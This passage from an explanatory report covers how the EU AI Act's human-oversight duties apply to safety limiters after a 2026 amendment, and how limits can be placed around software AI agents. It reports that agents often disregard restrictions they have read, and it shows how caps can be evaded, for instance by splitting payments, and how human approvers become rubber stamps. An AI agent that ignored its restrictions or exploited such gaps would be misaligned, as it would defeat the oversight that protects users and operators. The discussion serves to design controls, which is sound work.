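A limiter can provide part of what Article 14 requires, especially the safe stop. A recital of the Act, which explains its purpose, also calls for built-in operational constraints that the system itself cannot override, where appropriate, and a limiter fits this description well. But Article 14 requires oversight by people, so a limiter cannot satisfy it alone. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

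The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. These products include lifts and medical devices, so the later date could apply to a drug pump with a learned controller.

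Many of the machines that limiters protect fall outside both groups. Cars, trains and aircraft come under Section B, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, explains that the AI Act does not directly apply to Section B products for most purposes. Their own sectoral laws will eventually include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14.

The amendment also moved machinery, such as warehouse robots, from Section A to Section B. The European Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives the deadline as 2 August 2028. Even for products still in Section A, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including those of Article 14, where product law protects people at least as well. That provision,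 as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, sets a deadline of 2 August 2027 for the Commission's supplementary rules.

The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. A system qualifies only if its provider intends it to serve a safety function, which excludes systems intended solely for performance optimisation or automation. If a network only saves energy in a heating plant while a limiter with fixed rules prevents overheating, the network may not count as a safety component and the limiter may not count as AI, so Article 14 might apply to neither.

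This gives providers a good reason to separate the two functions, but they should be cautious about relying on it. Under the amending law, the definition is meant to cover AI systems that could harm people or property, and a network that would overheat the plant without its limiter might still count as one. Other safety laws still apply.

### AI agents without a physical bound

AI agents that work with software can do harm without moving anything physical. Li and colleagues found that these agents often disregard restrictions they have read, so they too need a limit imposed from outside.

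Part of the method carries over easily to software agents. An agent can pay a bill, send an email or delete a file only through a software tool, so a gate in front of the tools can check every request. Thresholds work when the harm is countable. With a cap of €100 per payment, an agent could still spend €4,950 in fifty payments of €99, but a daily cap of €500 would stop it after the fifth. Like the vehicle's speed, the running total is a state that builds up over many commands, each of which looks harmless.

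For most other actions, nobody has an approximate physical model. Designers can calculate a vehicle's stopping distance from its speed and brakes, but they have no formula to predict what a customer will do after reading an email, or whether a change to a program will let an attacker in next month. Without such predictions, they can't calculate a safe set.

People can write crude rules about sequences of actions. For example, a rule can bar an agent that has read a confidential file from sending anything outside the company for the rest of the task. This prevents one kind of leak, but it also blocks harmless messages, such as a reply about lunch. Similarly, a rule that always brakes at 40 metres will brake unnecessarily at low speeds.

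A fallback is also harder to find for software agents. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the data incomplete in both places. If the system can undo an action, the designer can use the undo as the fallback, for instance by keeping deleted files for 30 days. This doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as publishing a password or sending an email that someone has already read.

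A workable design might let reversible actions through, cap those that can be counted and send the rest to a person for approval. But if an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and the gate refers a fifth of them, the person has 18 seconds for each and will soon approve them without reading. If the gate refers only two an hour, the person has time to consider both, but the gate has to identify which two of the thousand could do lasting harm. A short formula does this for the vehicle, but doing it for the agent may take another learned model, whose mistakes the person would never see.
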